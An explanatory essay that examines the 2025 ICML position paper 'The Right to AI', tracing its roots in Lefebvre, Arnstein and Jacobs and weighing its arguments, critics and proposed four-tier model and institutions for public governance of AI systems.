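# "The Right to AI": a 2025 proposal for public control over AI systems

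## What the paper claims and where its ideas come from

The Right to AI is a proposed right of people and communities to shape, criticise and govern the AI systems that affect them. Four researchers at the Université de Montréal and Mila, an AI research institute in the same city, published the proposal in July 2025 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main conferences in the field. In *Position: The Right to AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) define it as the right of individuals and communities whose lives AI systems shape to "meaningfully participate in the development and governance" of those systems.

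"Development" covers the choices made before anyone uses a system, such as its purpose, the data that goes into it and how its success is measured. "Governance" covers what comes later, including who may audit the system and who may stop it. The right belongs to communities as well as individuals, unlike the more familiar right of one person to see or delete their own data. The definition depends heavily on the word "meaningfully" but doesn't explain it, so the authors drew on 1960s writers on cities to give it a meaning.

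According to the lay summary of *Position: The Right to AI*, a small group of companies and institutions handles most of the design and governance of AI, and the public has little part in it. The paper objects to this and ends with an imagined restaurant in 2035, the only one in town, where the chefs have already chosen each guest's meal, keep the recipes hidden and don't answer questions. Better cooking would not meet the objection, because the guests would still have no say in what they eat.

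### The authors and the text

Rashid Mushkani, Hugo Berard, Allison Cohen and Shin Koseki wrote the paper. Mushkani, then a doctoral student at the university's school of urban planning and landscape architecture, led the argument and the writing. Berard and Cohen contributed to the argument, and Koseki, Mushkani's thesis supervisor, also supervised the paper. Mushkani (2026) describes this division of labour in *The urban right to AI*, the thesis that later included the paper as a chapter. The paper was written for a machine-learning conference, but its lead author and its theory both come from city planning.

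ICML has a separate track for position papers, which argue for what people in the field ought to do rather than report a research advance. In its 2025 call, ICML said it would judge submissions mainly on whether they presented a compelling position that deserved more exposure, even if the reviewer disagreed. Authors had to support their position with reasoning and, where appropriate, evidence, and include an "Alternative Views" section that answered at least one serious opposing position. Acceptance therefore means that reviewers thought the Right to AI was worth discussing, not necessarily that they agreed with it.

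The call also required a title that states the position, and it gave "Position: Psychic Quantum Atelic Learning" as a joke example of one that does not. "Position: The Right to AI" similarly names a topic more than it states a position. The one-clause definition is also incomplete, because it does not specify who has a duty to deliver the right. Mushkani addressed that question a year later in a thesis that assigns duties to city governments.

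In a short abstract for PAIRS 2025, a symposium on participatory AI, the authors drew on two writers, Henri Lefebvre and Jane Jacobs, and used three case studies: a project on evaluating public spaces, another on visualising urban designs, and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, in which the company asked members of the public to help write a language model's rules. In the full paper, they added a third writer, Sherry Arnstein, and her way of measuring how much power people have. They posted a preprint with nine case studies on 29 January 2025, one day before ICML's deadline for full papers, and revised it on 8 May. The final version was published in the proceedings of the July conference and is 21 pages long, including references and appendices.

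### Lefebvre's right to the city

Lefebvre was a French Marxist philosopher who moved from rural sociology to the study of cities in the 1960s. *The Right to the City* (Lefebvre, 1968) starts from two ways of valuing a thing. The use value of a square is what it is good for in the lives of the people who use it, and its exchange value is the price it would sell for. Lefebvre called the city an *oeuvre*, a work like a cathedral or a painting, and contrasted it with a product, which someone makes to sell.

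He had medieval towns in mind. Their factions fought one another but still added to the town, and the rich justified their privileges by paying for buildings and festivals. Lefebvre thought it a paradox that very oppressive societies had been so good at making oeuvres. Industry then subordinated the city to exchange value. The state and large firms came to treat it as a device for organising production and consumption, and planners cut it into zones.

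Lefebvre opposed this with a right that he described, in the title chapter of *The Right to the City*, as "like a cry and a demand". He wanted a renewed right to urban life, not "a simple visiting right". He expected the working class to win it, and he refused to give statesmen, experts or specialists control of the decisions. Architects and planners could propose forms and clear the way, but in his view only people living together could create new social relations. His remark about visiting has a close parallel in "The Right to AI", which calls for a "power right", meaning authority to change a system as well as permission to use it.

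Lefebvre's book is clearer about the general direction than about the details, and later readers have had to work out what the holders of this right would do. Mark Purcell (2014), in *Possible Worlds*, finds two elements in the right, participation and appropriation.

On Purcell's reading, participation means that inhabitants come to manage the making of urban space themselves. Speaking at a public hearing or sitting on a citizens' panel does not count. Lefebvre's model was workers taking over a factory and running it through a council, as Fiat workers did in Turin and Milan in 1919 and 1920, and he wanted to extend that practice to every area of life. If it spread far enough, officials, developers and professional planners would become unnecessary and the state would wither away.

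Appropriation concerns ownership. When a developer buys a plot of land, property law gives the developer wide control over what it becomes, and the neighbours need not have any role. Lefebvre thought this took something from inhabitants, because the city properly belongs to the people who live in it. In his idea of the oeuvre, the two elements are connected, since people have a claim on the city because they take part in making it. *The Right to the City: An Emancipating Concept*, an essay in Metropolitics, explains Lefebvre's right to the oeuvre as a right to participatory activity.

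Mushkani and colleagues adopt participation as their main theme and keep appropriation only for data. They hold that society as a whole produces the data AI depends on, and that people should therefore own and manage it collectively. They do not say the same of the companies or their models, where they aim to reconcile private ownership with public oversight. They present the Right to AI as a complement to markets and central regulation.

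Lefebvre wanted to get beyond both capitalism and the state. Purcell says this separates him from most of the modern campaigns that use his phrase, which ask a liberal state to add one more right to those it already guarantees. Brazil's City Statute, for example, makes the authorities weigh the social use of land alongside its market value but leaves property rights in place. The Right to AI belongs with these milder versions. The difference shows in Mushkani's thesis, where Lefebvre objects to cities governed "solely" by technocrats and markets. According to Purcell, Lefebvre wanted neither in charge at all.

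The milder version is easier to write into law, but Lefebvre's argument does not directly support it. He thought inhabitants had a claim on the city because they make it by living there. Someone denied a loan by an algorithm has not made the algorithm in that way, and may have supplied none of its data. That person's claim needs a different argument, and "The Right to AI" bases one on the premise that AI has become societal infrastructure.

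### Arnstein's ladder

Lefebvre had already criticised participation that changes nothing, which he called the "ideology of participation". In his account, the authorities put on some show of information and activity, obtain people's consent while conceding little, and everyone becomes passive again. Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen involvement in its urban programmes, made much the same complaint and developed it into a scale in her 1969 article "A Ladder of Citizen Participation". The article reproduces a 1968 French student poster that conjugates the verb "to participate" through I, you, he and we, and ends with "they profit".

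Her ladder ranks eight kinds of public involvement by a single measure, how much power citizens have over the result.

| Rung | Group | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | Officials seat citizens on a powerless committee to win their support |
| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | Officials treat a grievance as a fault in the people who bring it |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Officials announce plans and offer no real channel for reply |
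| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | Officials collect opinions through surveys and hearings and promise nothing |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | A few citizens join a board on which officials can outvote them |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Citizens and officials share decisions under rules that neither side can change alone |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Citizens hold a majority of the seats, or a veto |
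| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Citizens run the programme or institution themselves |

Tokenism is the group that matters most for AI, because it can look very much like real participation. People receive information and give their views, perhaps to someone who listens carefully, but they cannot change the decision.

Montréal, the authors' own city, offers an example, though it is not one of Arnstein's. It adopted a Charter of Rights and Responsibilities in 2006 after long consultation with civic groups. As Purcell describes it, the charter promises residents participation in urban decisions and affordable housing, among other things. Residents who believe the city has broken a promise may complain to an ombudsman, who can try to mediate. If mediation fails, the ombudsman can file a report with the city saying that the resident was right, but the charter rules out its own use in court.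 Purcell calls such provisions "quasi-rights". On Arnstein's ladder they come closest to consultation, because the city has to hear the complaint but cannot be forced to act on it.

Readers can use Arnstein's ladder to check whether the public is "meaningfully" involved in decisions about AI. If a company surveys users about how its chatbot should behave and then decides alone, that counts as consultation, even if it surveys a hundred thousand people. For Arnstein, power starts at partnership, where citizens can hold up a decision they oppose.

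Arnstein's ladder doesn't determine how much public control the Right to AI requires. Partnership and citizen control would both satisfy the one-clause definition, but they would demand very different things of a hospital or a software company. The authors treat citizen control as the fullest form of the right and place it at the top of their own four-tier model. Arnstein warned that the ladder is a simplification, since neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc. Her warning matters more for AI than for a housing project, because people living around a building site at least share a neighbourhood, while those affected by a language model may have nothing else in common.

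### Jacobs and what residents know

"The Right to AI" draws on Lefebvre and Arnstein for their ideas about what citizens are owed. From Jane Jacobs, an American writer who fought highway building in New York, it takes the argument that residents know things planners miss. In *The Death and Life of Great American Cities* (1961), Jacobs described a Boston planner who told her the North End was the city's worst slum, although his own figures showed that its rates of delinquency, disease and infant mortality were among the lowest in Boston. Residents knew that their streets worked, but the planner had learned to see crowded old streets as a sign of decay and trusted that lesson over his figures.

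Lefebvre admired her account of street life. Purcell quotes him using one of her street scenes as an example of appropriation, in which a group of inhabitants makes a street its own. Mushkani applies her argument to AI in the thesis. If developers train and test a system only on distant datasets and expert benchmarks, they risk building a partial view of a place into the tools that officials use to see it. A model that scores streets from photographs could repeat the Boston planner's mistake across a whole city, and its scores would look more objective than his opinion did.

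This is probably the easiest of the three arguments for an engineer to accept, since it promises better systems, but it doesn't establish that residents should have power over them. A planning office can learn what residents know from a good survey and still make every decision itself, which leaves the residents on Arnstein's fourth rung. The case for giving them power needs a further premise, either that officials or companies will ignore inconvenient answers unless someone can force them to listen, or that people have a claim to decide regardless of what they know. Mushkani moves directly from the value of local knowledge to a standing capacity for residents to reshape a system's objectives, data and limits.

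Participatory AI means involving affected people in designing, training, evaluating or overseeing AI systems. It was well under way before 2025, and researchers had worked with patients, farmers, aid workers and speakers of African languages with little data. Most of these projects consulted people but left the final decisions to whoever ran the project. Mushkani and colleagues also demand that the affected people themselves have the power to decide.

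## The argument for a right to govern AI, and the objections to it

In an appendix, Mushkani and colleagues reduce their case for this power to three steps:

1. AI increasingly functions as societal infrastructure.
2. People have a right to help shape and govern the infrastructure that affects their lives.
3. Therefore people have a Right to AI.

The conclusion follows if AI is infrastructure and people may govern infrastructure. "The Right to AI" spends a section on the first premise. For the second, it cites the legal scholar Yochai Benkler and offers four grounds, but these mostly concern AI itself and would be just as strong if AI were not infrastructure. The paper therefore gives little reason to believe that people have a right to help run other infrastructure, such as the electricity grid.

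### Is AI infrastructure?

"The Right to AI" defines infrastructure by three properties: broad impact on society, an essential role in daily life and a need for collective management. It says that AI "arguably meets these criteria" and singles out foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. In the conference slides, *Right to AI*, Mushkani (2025) called AI "increasingly as fundamental as electricity, education, or public transportation".

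AI as a whole has broad impact, since hospitals, schools, banks and employers all use it. But people govern particular systems, and these vary a great deal. A hospital's triage model and the opponent in a chess game are both AI, but only the triage model plausibly belongs in the same category as the water supply. "The Right to AI" doesn't provide a way to distinguish between these two kinds of system.

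"The Right to AI" gives credit approval, job screening and welfare administration as examples of AI's essential role. In each case, an institution uses AI on people who may never use the system themselves. A credit-scoring model matters to loan applicants because they can't avoid it, not because they need it the way they need electricity. That may be a better reason than usefulness for giving people a say, but it makes AI look more like a court or a tax office than a power station. The reverse is true of chatbots, which people find useful and can usually swap for another.

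The need for collective management is the weakest part of the test, because "need" has two meanings. A road network needs someone to coordinate it in the sense that the roads will not meet otherwise. AI does not need collective management in this sense, since companies already build and run models with little public involvement, which is what "The Right to AI" objects to. The criterion must therefore mean that the public ought to manage AI. This reading fits the paper's argument that AI embeds political and cultural assumptions and may reinforce inequities without participatory oversight. But whether the public ought to manage AI is the question the argument set out to settle, so the criterion assumes much of the conclusion.

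The simplest repair is to drop the criterion. AI would then count as infrastructure because many people depend on it or cannot avoid it, which a sceptic can check. The argument would then depend on the premise that people have a right to govern infrastructure, and that premise may not justify as much citizen control as the authors want. "The Right to AI" says that AI's reach justifies a model of governance "akin to that of publicly regulated utilities". In a typical regulated utility, a company runs the network, a public commission sets prices and standards, and customers may speak at hearings. On Arnstein's ladder, the customers' role is consultation. The comparison therefore supports public regulation of AI much better than it supports control by citizens.

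Some critics reject the premise because AI is intangible, unlike water or electricity. "The Right to AI" replies that what matters is how far AI reaches into health care, education and politics. This reply is good enough, since a payments system is also intangible and a country plainly depends on it. A harder objection is that people who dislike one chatbot can switch to another, whereas a house has only one water main. AI's reach does not answer this objection, but the objection does not apply to systems that people cannot choose, such as one that assesses a loan applicant.

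The authors also consider whether the Right to AI is only a general right to infrastructure under a new name. They reply that AI's opacity, its reliance on global data and its changing capacity for automation call for a separate framework, so the Right to AI "refines" the general right. This explains why AI needs different tools, such as audits, but it also means that the underlying entitlement is still the general one. The reliance on global data also makes the right harder to exercise, because a neighbourhood can oversee a bus route far more easily than a model trained on text from all over the world.

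### What a power right is

The authors call the Right to AI a power right, a term that goes back to the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. Leif Wenar explains Hohfeld's scheme in the entry they cite, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005). Hohfeld broke rights down into four elements:

- **Privilege:** a person has a privilege to do something if they have no duty not to do it. Anyone may pick up a shell on a beach.
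- **Claim:** a person has a claim that someone else do something if the other person owes them a duty to do it. An employee has a claim to wages.
- **Power:** a person has a power if they can change their own or someone else's rights and duties. A ship's captain who orders a midshipman to scrub the deck gives the sailor a new duty.
- **Immunity:** a person has an immunity if someone else lacks the power to change their rights. The US Congress cannot give citizens a duty to kneel daily before a cross.

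Mushkani and colleagues call mere permission to use a technology a privilege right. They use "privilege" much as Hohfeld does, but they use "power" more loosely, to mean authority to change a system. In Hohfeld's sense, a power is the ability to change duties. An engineer who has permission to retrain a model can change the model but holds only a privilege. Residents hold a power if their vote obliges the developer to retrain the model or switch it off.

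Hohfeld's version is stricter and more useful because it gives a test for any proposed scheme, which is whether the public's input creates a new duty for anyone. An advisory panel fails this test even if the company listens closely. Residents would also need an immunity, or the company could abolish the panel after a vote it disliked.

The contrast between privileges and powers also leaves out claims, which are central to most other rights people have proposed for AI.

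| Right | What the holder gets | Form in Hohfeld's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Right to explanation | Reasons for a decision about them | Claim |
| Right to contest a decision | A fresh look at that decision | Power to start a review, with a claim that someone carry it out |
| Right of access to AI | Use of AI systems | Privilege if nobody may stop them, claim if someone must supply the system |
| Right to AI | A share in setting a system's aims, data and acceptable risks | Power |

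Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan application. With a right to explanation, the applicant may learn that the model counted a short job history against them. With a right to contest, they can ask a person to reconsider. Neither right changes how the model treats the next applicant. The Right to AI would let applicants and others help decide whether job history should count at all.

One person can use the narrower rights without organising anybody, and the bank clearly owes the duty, but these rights can still fail in practice. Rane (2025), in *AI's growing due process problem*, argues that models nobody can adequately explain, combined with strong trade secret protection, are fatal to due process, the US legal guarantee of fair procedure. A public body with power over the bank's model could order the bank to disclose how the model works, so a right to govern might help the individual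 rights to function. In the later thesis, Mushkani makes transparency and the ability to contest part of the Right to AI itself.

Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025), in *Should AI be Recognized as an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, start from almost the same premise as Mushkani and colleagues, that AI is becoming a "foundational layer of social, economic, and cognitive infrastructure". They worry that energy, networks and computing power are limited. As Help Net Security's *Should AI access be treated as a civil right across generations?* summarises the proposal, access to AI will shrink over time unless the underlying architecture changes, even if models keep improving. They therefore want a civil right of access to AI, whereas Mushkani and colleagues want a right to govern it. In the restaurant analogy, a right of access would guarantee everyone a meal but leave the chefs in charge.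 The premise that AI is infrastructure cannot decide between the two rights.

Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, distinguish four meanings of the phrase: wider use of AI, wider involvement in developing it, wider sharing of its profits and wider control over its governance. They warn against confusing democratisation with better access, and they give governance the main role because these goals can conflict. For example, if a company publishes a model for anyone to download, more people can use and develop it, but nobody can withdraw it later.

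### The appeal to human rights law

Mushkani and colleagues say the Right to AI builds on two United Nations precedents. They quote Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gives everyone a right to share in "scientific advancement and its benefits". The article does not mention a right to govern science. A developer could reply by citing its second paragraph, which protects authors' moral and material interests in their scientific work.

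They also write that the United Nations has recognised internet access as a fundamental right, which overstates the position. People usually have in mind a non-binding resolution that the Human Rights Council adopted in 2016. It affirms that the rights people have offline also apply online and condemns deliberate disruption of access, but it does not create a separate right to internet access. Even a full right of access would not be a right to govern, as the authors acknowledge when they propose to go beyond access.

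Article 21 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights would have been a better basis for the Right to AI, because it is also about power. It gives everyone the right to take part in the government of their country, "directly or through freely chosen representatives". But because it allows representation, a state could satisfy it by having an elected parliament regulate AI.

### Who holds the right, and who owes the duty

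The literature on Lefebvre's right to the city was vague in the same way. In *What kind of right is the right to the city?*, Attoh (2011) called rights in that literature a "black box" (quoted in Planners Network's *Whose right, to what city?*). Attoh asked whether the right to the city was a socio-economic right or a liberty right, whether it was legal or moral, and whether it was absolute or something other considerations can outweigh.

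Some of these answers are fairly clear for the Right to AI. It is a moral right, and the paper calls for new institutions to put it into practice. Other considerations can outweigh it, since the paper accepts that intellectual property law may continue to protect patents and licences while public deliberation settles the broader direction of AI.

It is harder to tell who holds the right. "The Right to AI" gives it to every affected individual and community. But a police force's burglary-prediction tool affects residents of the streets it sends officers to, burglary victims elsewhere and the officers themselves, and these groups may want opposite things from it. Writing about the right to the city, Planners Network asks why one group's right should matter more than another's. That question is at least as difficult for AI, since nobody can list everyone a general-purpose model affects, whereas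 a city can list its residents. If communities hold the right, someone also has to speak for each one, and its members may disagree with that person.

It is also unclear who would have to fulfil the right. Wenar reports the philosopher Onora O'Neill's argument that, without institutions, a right to goods or services such as health care has no definite duty-bearer, whereas the right not to be assaulted binds everyone from the start. The Right to AI has the same difficulty wherever it requires someone to fund a council or open up a dataset. Mushkani and colleagues divide the work among universities, local governments, civic groups, companies and philanthropies because, they reason, none of these can bring about structural change alone. The plan is sensible, but it means that if nothing happens, nobody in particular has broken a duty.

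In Hohfeld's scheme, a power also needs someone subject to it. To meet this requirement, the thesis proposes duties for cities, which can bind themselves and, through contracts, the firms they buy from. But purchasing rules cannot govern a bank's lending model or an employer's screening software, which are among the paper's main examples. Residents would need national legislation to gain power over these systems.

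### The four grounds

"The Right to AI" argues from democratic legitimacy that public decisions should include input from the people they affect, so citizens must have a right to deliberate on how AI systems use data, what they aim at and how people obtain redress. This argument works well for a welfare agency's algorithm, which exercises the authority of the state, but less well for private systems, because private decisions affect the public all the time. When a supermarket chain closes the only shop in a town, everyone there is affected, but few people think the residents are entitled to a vote. The paper needs an explanation of when a company's influence becomes enough like public authority to require public consent. The principle also requires only input, which a survey could provide.

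An appendix adds that respect for moral agency requires letting people help shape the systems that make decisions about their work, health care and policing, because otherwise they become passive subjects. On this view, good results might not be enough. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) distinguishes arguments like this one, which hold that imposing values on people is wrong whatever the outcome, from arguments that democratic methods produce better outcomes than experts do. It criticizes supporters of democratic AI for not always being explicit about which kind they rely on, and this criticism also fits Mushkani and colleagues, who use both. The difference matters because, if only outcomes count, an expert panel that removes more bias than a citizens' assembly should be in charge.

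The social justice argument is mainly about outcomes. Models generalise from large datasets, which may miss the values of minorities, so "The Right to AI" calls for several moral and cultural frameworks to inform the design. A system can indeed serve most people well and a minority badly, but participation doesn't reliably correct this. An assembly can also outvote a minority, and people with two jobs are less likely to attend. Anti-discrimination law or better data might protect minorities more. To justify public power on these grounds, the proposal would have to show that minorities do better when they hold some of that power, and it would probably have to give them a veto over certain decisions.

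The argument from epistemic autonomy concerns people's ability to form independent views about what is true or valuable. The authors argue that if a few organisations control the systems that filter information, they may homogenise culture and narrow what people can discuss. This is a strong reason to break up control over AI, but a weaker reason to give it to the public collectively, because a citizens' assembly that decided how every chatbot should discuss religion would also be a single authority over what people read. Someone who cares about independent thought might prefer ten competing chatbots. The authors want both individuals and communities to determine their own "epistemic conditions", but they do not explain what happens when a community wants to restrict what one of its members can find out.

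The authors' last argument is that data is socially produced, so people should own it collectively. They also object to "data enclosure", in which a company trains a model on public material and then charges for the model or restricts access to it. They have a good case that contributors deserve something back, but collective ownership is much harder to justify. On Wenar's account, owning a computer includes a privilege to use it, a claim against others using it, powers to lend, sell or abandon it, and an immunity against others lending, selling or abandoning it. A community could have a claim to payment for its data, or a power to refuse certain uses, without having all the other rights of ownership. The authors don't say which of these rights they mean.

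"The Right to AI" compares data to the shared resources that the political economist Elinor Ostrom studied. Her best-known cases were fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems, where one person's use leaves less for others. Copying a dataset leaves the original intact, so the worry about overuse does not apply to data, although the worry about exclusion does. Collective ownership may also conflict with the control over personal information that the paper defends in an appendix. If a town owns its residents' medical data, a majority could vote to share the records of someone who objects.

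### The wider dispute over democratising AI

ICML accepted the paper as a poster, below the track's oral and spotlight papers (dblp, *42nd ICML 2025*, 2025). The paper joined an older and more general argument about public participation in AI. In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes broad and direct participation in AI in general. Himmelreich argues that the case for it is weak because AI does not create a need for legitimation that participation would meet, and that participation duplicates existing governance. Himmelreich also argues that participation uses up resources in ways that lead to injustice, creates moral blind spots and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompted the call for it.

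The duplication objection is stronger for the welfare algorithm, which a legislature, courts and auditors already oversee, than for a chatbot company whose decisions no public body reviews. Participation is a burden in both cases, especially for the people the social justice argument is supposed to help. Himmelreich does not want to leave AI to companies, however, and proposes making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

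Another general objection is that democratic control of large models is impossible. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) calls the democratisation of large language models "illusory" because of the immense technical, organisational and energy demands of building them, and likens such AI to nuclear power, which only powerful entities can run. This is persuasive about who can build a large model, but it doesn't follow that the public cannot govern one. In 1978 Austrians voted in a referendum against opening a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and it never went into operation. The voters could not have run the plant, but they had power over it in Hohfeld's sense.

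In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) defend democratisation against eight arguments of this general kind, which they consider initially plausible but mistaken. They accept that democratising AI may have real drawbacks. They argue that people should not dismiss it too early or for bad reasons, which leaves open whether there are good reasons to dismiss it.

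In a separate essay, *How to really democratize AI*, Zimmermann answers the complaint that democracies decide badly by arguing that control by corporate boards and technology elites is worse. To the complaint that democratic control is impossible, Zimmermann replies that such fatalism is self-fulfilling, since power stays where it is if the public remains passive. One of the essay's examples is German states' use of police software from the US company Palantir under names that hide its origin, such as HessenData. Zimmermann wants journalists and activists to expose such deals so that citizens can influence them before officials sign. These arguments are a good answer to someone who would leave AI to companies, but they do not answer Himmelreich, whose alternative is better democratic government.

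### Markets and regulators

Mushkani and colleagues discuss two rivals to their proposal, one based on markets and the other on the state. The case for markets is that people can choose the AI that suits them without winning a vote. A minority with unusual tastes can buy a product made for it, and a company with a bad product loses customers.

A market approach only works if people can leave, so a good proposal has to make sure that they can. According to MINT Lab's *Accepted at ICML 2025* (2025), Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar argue that AI agents controlled by platform companies could reinforce surveillance and lock users in. They propose agents that users control, supported by public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms do not own, open technical standards, and reforms to competition policy. These measures would serve epistemic autonomy rather well.

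"The Right to AI" replies that markets can overlook communities without purchasing power. This reply is decisive for the loan applicant, because the vendor's customer is the bank and the vendor has every reason to please it. It is less decisive for chatbots, because a government could subsidise access for people who cannot pay.

Supporters of central regulation argue that elections give everyone a say, including people with no time for assemblies. A legislature can compel a company to act, pay for inspectors and set the same rules for the whole country, and voters can replace its members. The European Union's AI Act, which "The Right to AI" mentions, already places binding obligations on high-risk systems. Supporters also argue that local citizen bodies may lack expertise, produce inconsistent rules or entrench local prejudice.

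"The Right to AI" concedes much of this objection. It argues that local bodies could adapt AI to their communities while the state maintains broad standards, and that careful methods of resolving conflicts could limit local bias. It does not settle whose decision stands if a local body rejects a national standard. If the state's decision always stands, residents still have a power, but the state can override it.

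This reply also seems to conflict with the paper's introduction, where the authors' core thesis is that a citizen-engaged process is the "optimal approach to AI governance". In the section on alternatives, they describe participation as a "missing dimension" that complements markets and central regulation. The two statements are compatible if the best system combines all three. But then the thesis is only that a mixture with some public participation is better than one without it, and the authors give no rule for how much authority citizens should have. To defend a stronger claim, they would have to compare citizen bodies with well-run regulation and real competition, but they give each alternative only one paragraph. The lay summary on the conference website makes an even weaker claim, that people "should have opportunities to participate" in decisions about AI, which a public hearing would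 satisfy.

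## Four levels of public control and the institutions they need

Mushkani and colleagues compare arrangements for public control using a four-tier model that adapts Arnstein's ladder to AI. They sort arrangements by how much agency the people affected have, how transparent the decisions are and how inclusive the process is. They do not say how much authority citizens should have over any particular system.

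In the consumer-based tier, developers decide and the public uses the product. People may fill in a survey or a feedback form, but nobody has to act on their answers. "The Right to AI" grants that this is convenient, but users can do little about a biased result and have weak means of redress.

In the private organization-led tier, a company still decides, but it builds some public feedback into its procedures. The weakness is a conflict of interest, since the company judges how much weight to give comments that might cost it money. "The Right to AI" says that communities keep "a delegated form of influence" in this tier. The wording is confusing because Arnstein's "delegated power" means a majority of the seats or a veto, while this tier offers consultation or placation. The paper cites Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, which fits this tier because Anthropic set up the exercise and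 remained free to decide what to do with the result.

In the government-controlled tier, public agencies set binding rules on matters such as privacy and discrimination, and they may consult the public. They can enforce these rules, but they may overlook local knowledge or follow their own agendas. In the thesis, Mushkani cites the European Union's AI Act at this tier. The Act lets anyone who suspects a breach complain to a national authority, but it gives them no vote on how the authority responds. The Act has far more legal force than Anthropic's exercise, but it leaves an ordinary person on about the same rung of Arnstein's ladder.

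In the citizen-controlled tier, communities set a system's objectives, ethical limits and performance measures. They might do so through citizen assemblies, cooperatives that own training data, or data trusts, which manage data on behalf of the people it comes from. "The Right to AI" warns that this requires strong institutional support, ways of settling conflicts and technical expertise.

Mushkani and colleagues also describe how a system could move up the levels. It moves beyond the consumer-based level when communities set up regular feedback channels and work with companies to revise product plans or data-sharing agreements. It becomes government-controlled when the law requires community audits or creates councils with some power over deployment. To reach citizen control, it then needs data trusts with legally enforceable ownership, and people need education to use their authority well.

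This account describes each step but doesn't explain why those in power would agree to take it. A company gains little by moving from feedback it can ignore to decisions it must follow. The steps also don't have to happen in this order, since a legislature can regulate a product whose maker never consulted anyone.

### A borough decides which sidewalks to repair

In the thesis, Mushkani describes a borough that wants to remove barriers for people with mobility impairments, older adults and carers with strollers. It cannot afford to rebuild every sidewalk and crossing at once, so its staff commission a model that scores streets by predicted accessibility and comfort and displays the scores as an "inclusivity heatmap". Mushkani warns that such scores can dominate meetings and timelines because they are easy to compare and rank, even though they do not resolve conflicts over values.

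An invented example shows how much depends on the weight given to each criterion. Suppose the model rates streets from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), and the borough repairs the street with the lowest score first. Elm Street gets 2 for access and 4 for comfort, while Mill Street gets 3 for access and 2 for comfort. If the two criteria count equally, Elm Street scores 3 and Mill Street 2.5, so Mill Street is repaired first. If access counts for three quarters of the score, Elm Street scores 2.5 and Mill Street 2.75, so Elm Street is repaired first. A wheelchair user on Elm Street and a nervous pedestrian on Mill Street want different weights, and a more accurate model would not resolve their disagreement.

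Mushkani does not take the borough through the four tiers. The table below is an illustration of how each might work.

| Tier | Who chooses the criteria | Who can audit the model | Who can stop its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer-based | The vendor, which sells a finished product | The vendor | The vendor, or the borough by cancelling its subscription |
| Private organization-led | The vendor, after hearing from a panel of residents | The vendor, which publishes a summary | The vendor, or the borough if its contract allows |
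| Government-controlled | The elected council, after a public consultation | City auditors with access to the model and data | The council |
| Citizen-controlled | A residents' assembly, with advice from engineers | Auditors chosen by the assembly | The assembly, by a vote that binds the borough |

Suppose a resident notices that the model gave a high score to a sidewalk that looks wide and clear in summer photographs, although snowbanks block it every winter. Under the consumer-based arrangement, she can fill in the vendor's form. Under the private organization-led arrangement, she may get to explain the problem to the panel, and the vendor may or may not fix it. If the council is in charge, she can speak at a hearing and vote against the councillors who ignored her. An assembly could order a winter survey the same evening, but if she isn't a member, she has to persuade the people who are.

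### How well the tiers measure power

The resident's position under the assembly points to a flaw in the model. Its tiers are ordered by who governs, whereas Arnstein ranked how much power citizens hold. If a council put the heatmap's criteria to a binding referendum, every voter would share in the decision, but the arrangement would still look government-controlled. An assembly of fifteen volunteers would count as citizen-controlled even if most residents had no influence over it.

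Agency, transparency and inclusivity also do not necessarily increase together. A vendor could publish its whole model without letting anyone change it. A borough could hear from ten thousand residents and ignore them all, while a small cooperative could give its members complete control and exclude everyone else. The political scientist Archon Fung avoided this problem in *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance* (2006) by considering separately who takes part, how they communicate and reach decisions, and how much authority they have. Fung also argued that more citizen control is not always better, and that a consultative role is more appropriate in some settings.

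In *The snakes and ladders of user involvement* (2006), an article about health services, Jonathan Tritter and Alison McCallum argued that Arnstein's emphasis on power leaves out the different kinds of knowledge that patients and professionals bring, and that for some people taking part is itself the goal. This is a good reason not to dismiss a project merely because it ranks low on the ladder. It is a weaker objection to the Right to AI, which is explicitly a claim to power. A project in which patients help improve a diagnostic tool but have no control over it can be worthwhile, but it does not fulfill that right.

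The citizen-controlled tier also relies heavily on local bodies. In *Urban Democracy and the Local Trap* (2006), Purcell warned against assuming that local decisions are inherently more democratic than larger-scale ones. If each borough's assembly controlled its own repair budget, a rich borough could spend money on benches while a poor one still lacked ramps, and only a citywide body could move money between them.

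In the thesis, Mushkani calls the tiers "ideal types" and accepts that cities may combine government and citizen control. As ideal types, the tiers are a useful rough vocabulary, but asking who sets the criteria, who can audit the system and who can stop it is more informative than naming its tier.

### The recommended institutions

Mushkani and colleagues begin their recommendations with education. Universities, civic groups and local governments would run workshops and produce open teaching materials so that residents and officials can question a system's design. Developers would add translation and simpler interfaces so that people can take part without writing code. These measures would help people use the power they already have, but would not give them more.

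Local AI councils are the obvious place for that power. "The Right to AI" proposes that municipalities, civic groups and companies set them up "with advisory roles", and says that the councils may gain decision-making authority over time. Mushkani's conference slides also call for "genuine advisory roles". Arnstein would call an advisory council tokenism, even if its advice is genuine. Starting this way may be sensible, since a new council has to learn its job, but the authors set no date or condition for handing over authority. They warn that repeated consultation without results can cause "participation fatigue", which is likely in a council that stays advisory.

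Data trusts could have more leverage. "The Right to AI" proposes that they govern training data, consent and the distribution of benefits, so a trust could refuse a developer the data it needs or attach conditions. But a trust can only bargain over data that the developer cannot get elsewhere. A vendor that builds the heatmap from openly available street photographs would not need the residents' permission, so the borough would have to impose conditions through its contract.

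"The Right to AI" also calls for audits that both experts and laypeople can follow, and panels of mediators to handle ethical disputes and conflicts between groups. It does not say whether a panel's decisions would be binding. Another proposal is local adaptation, in which residents and developers fine-tune a general model by training it further on a smaller local dataset. This can make the model better suited to local languages and customs, but the original developer still controls the underlying model and may change or withdraw it.

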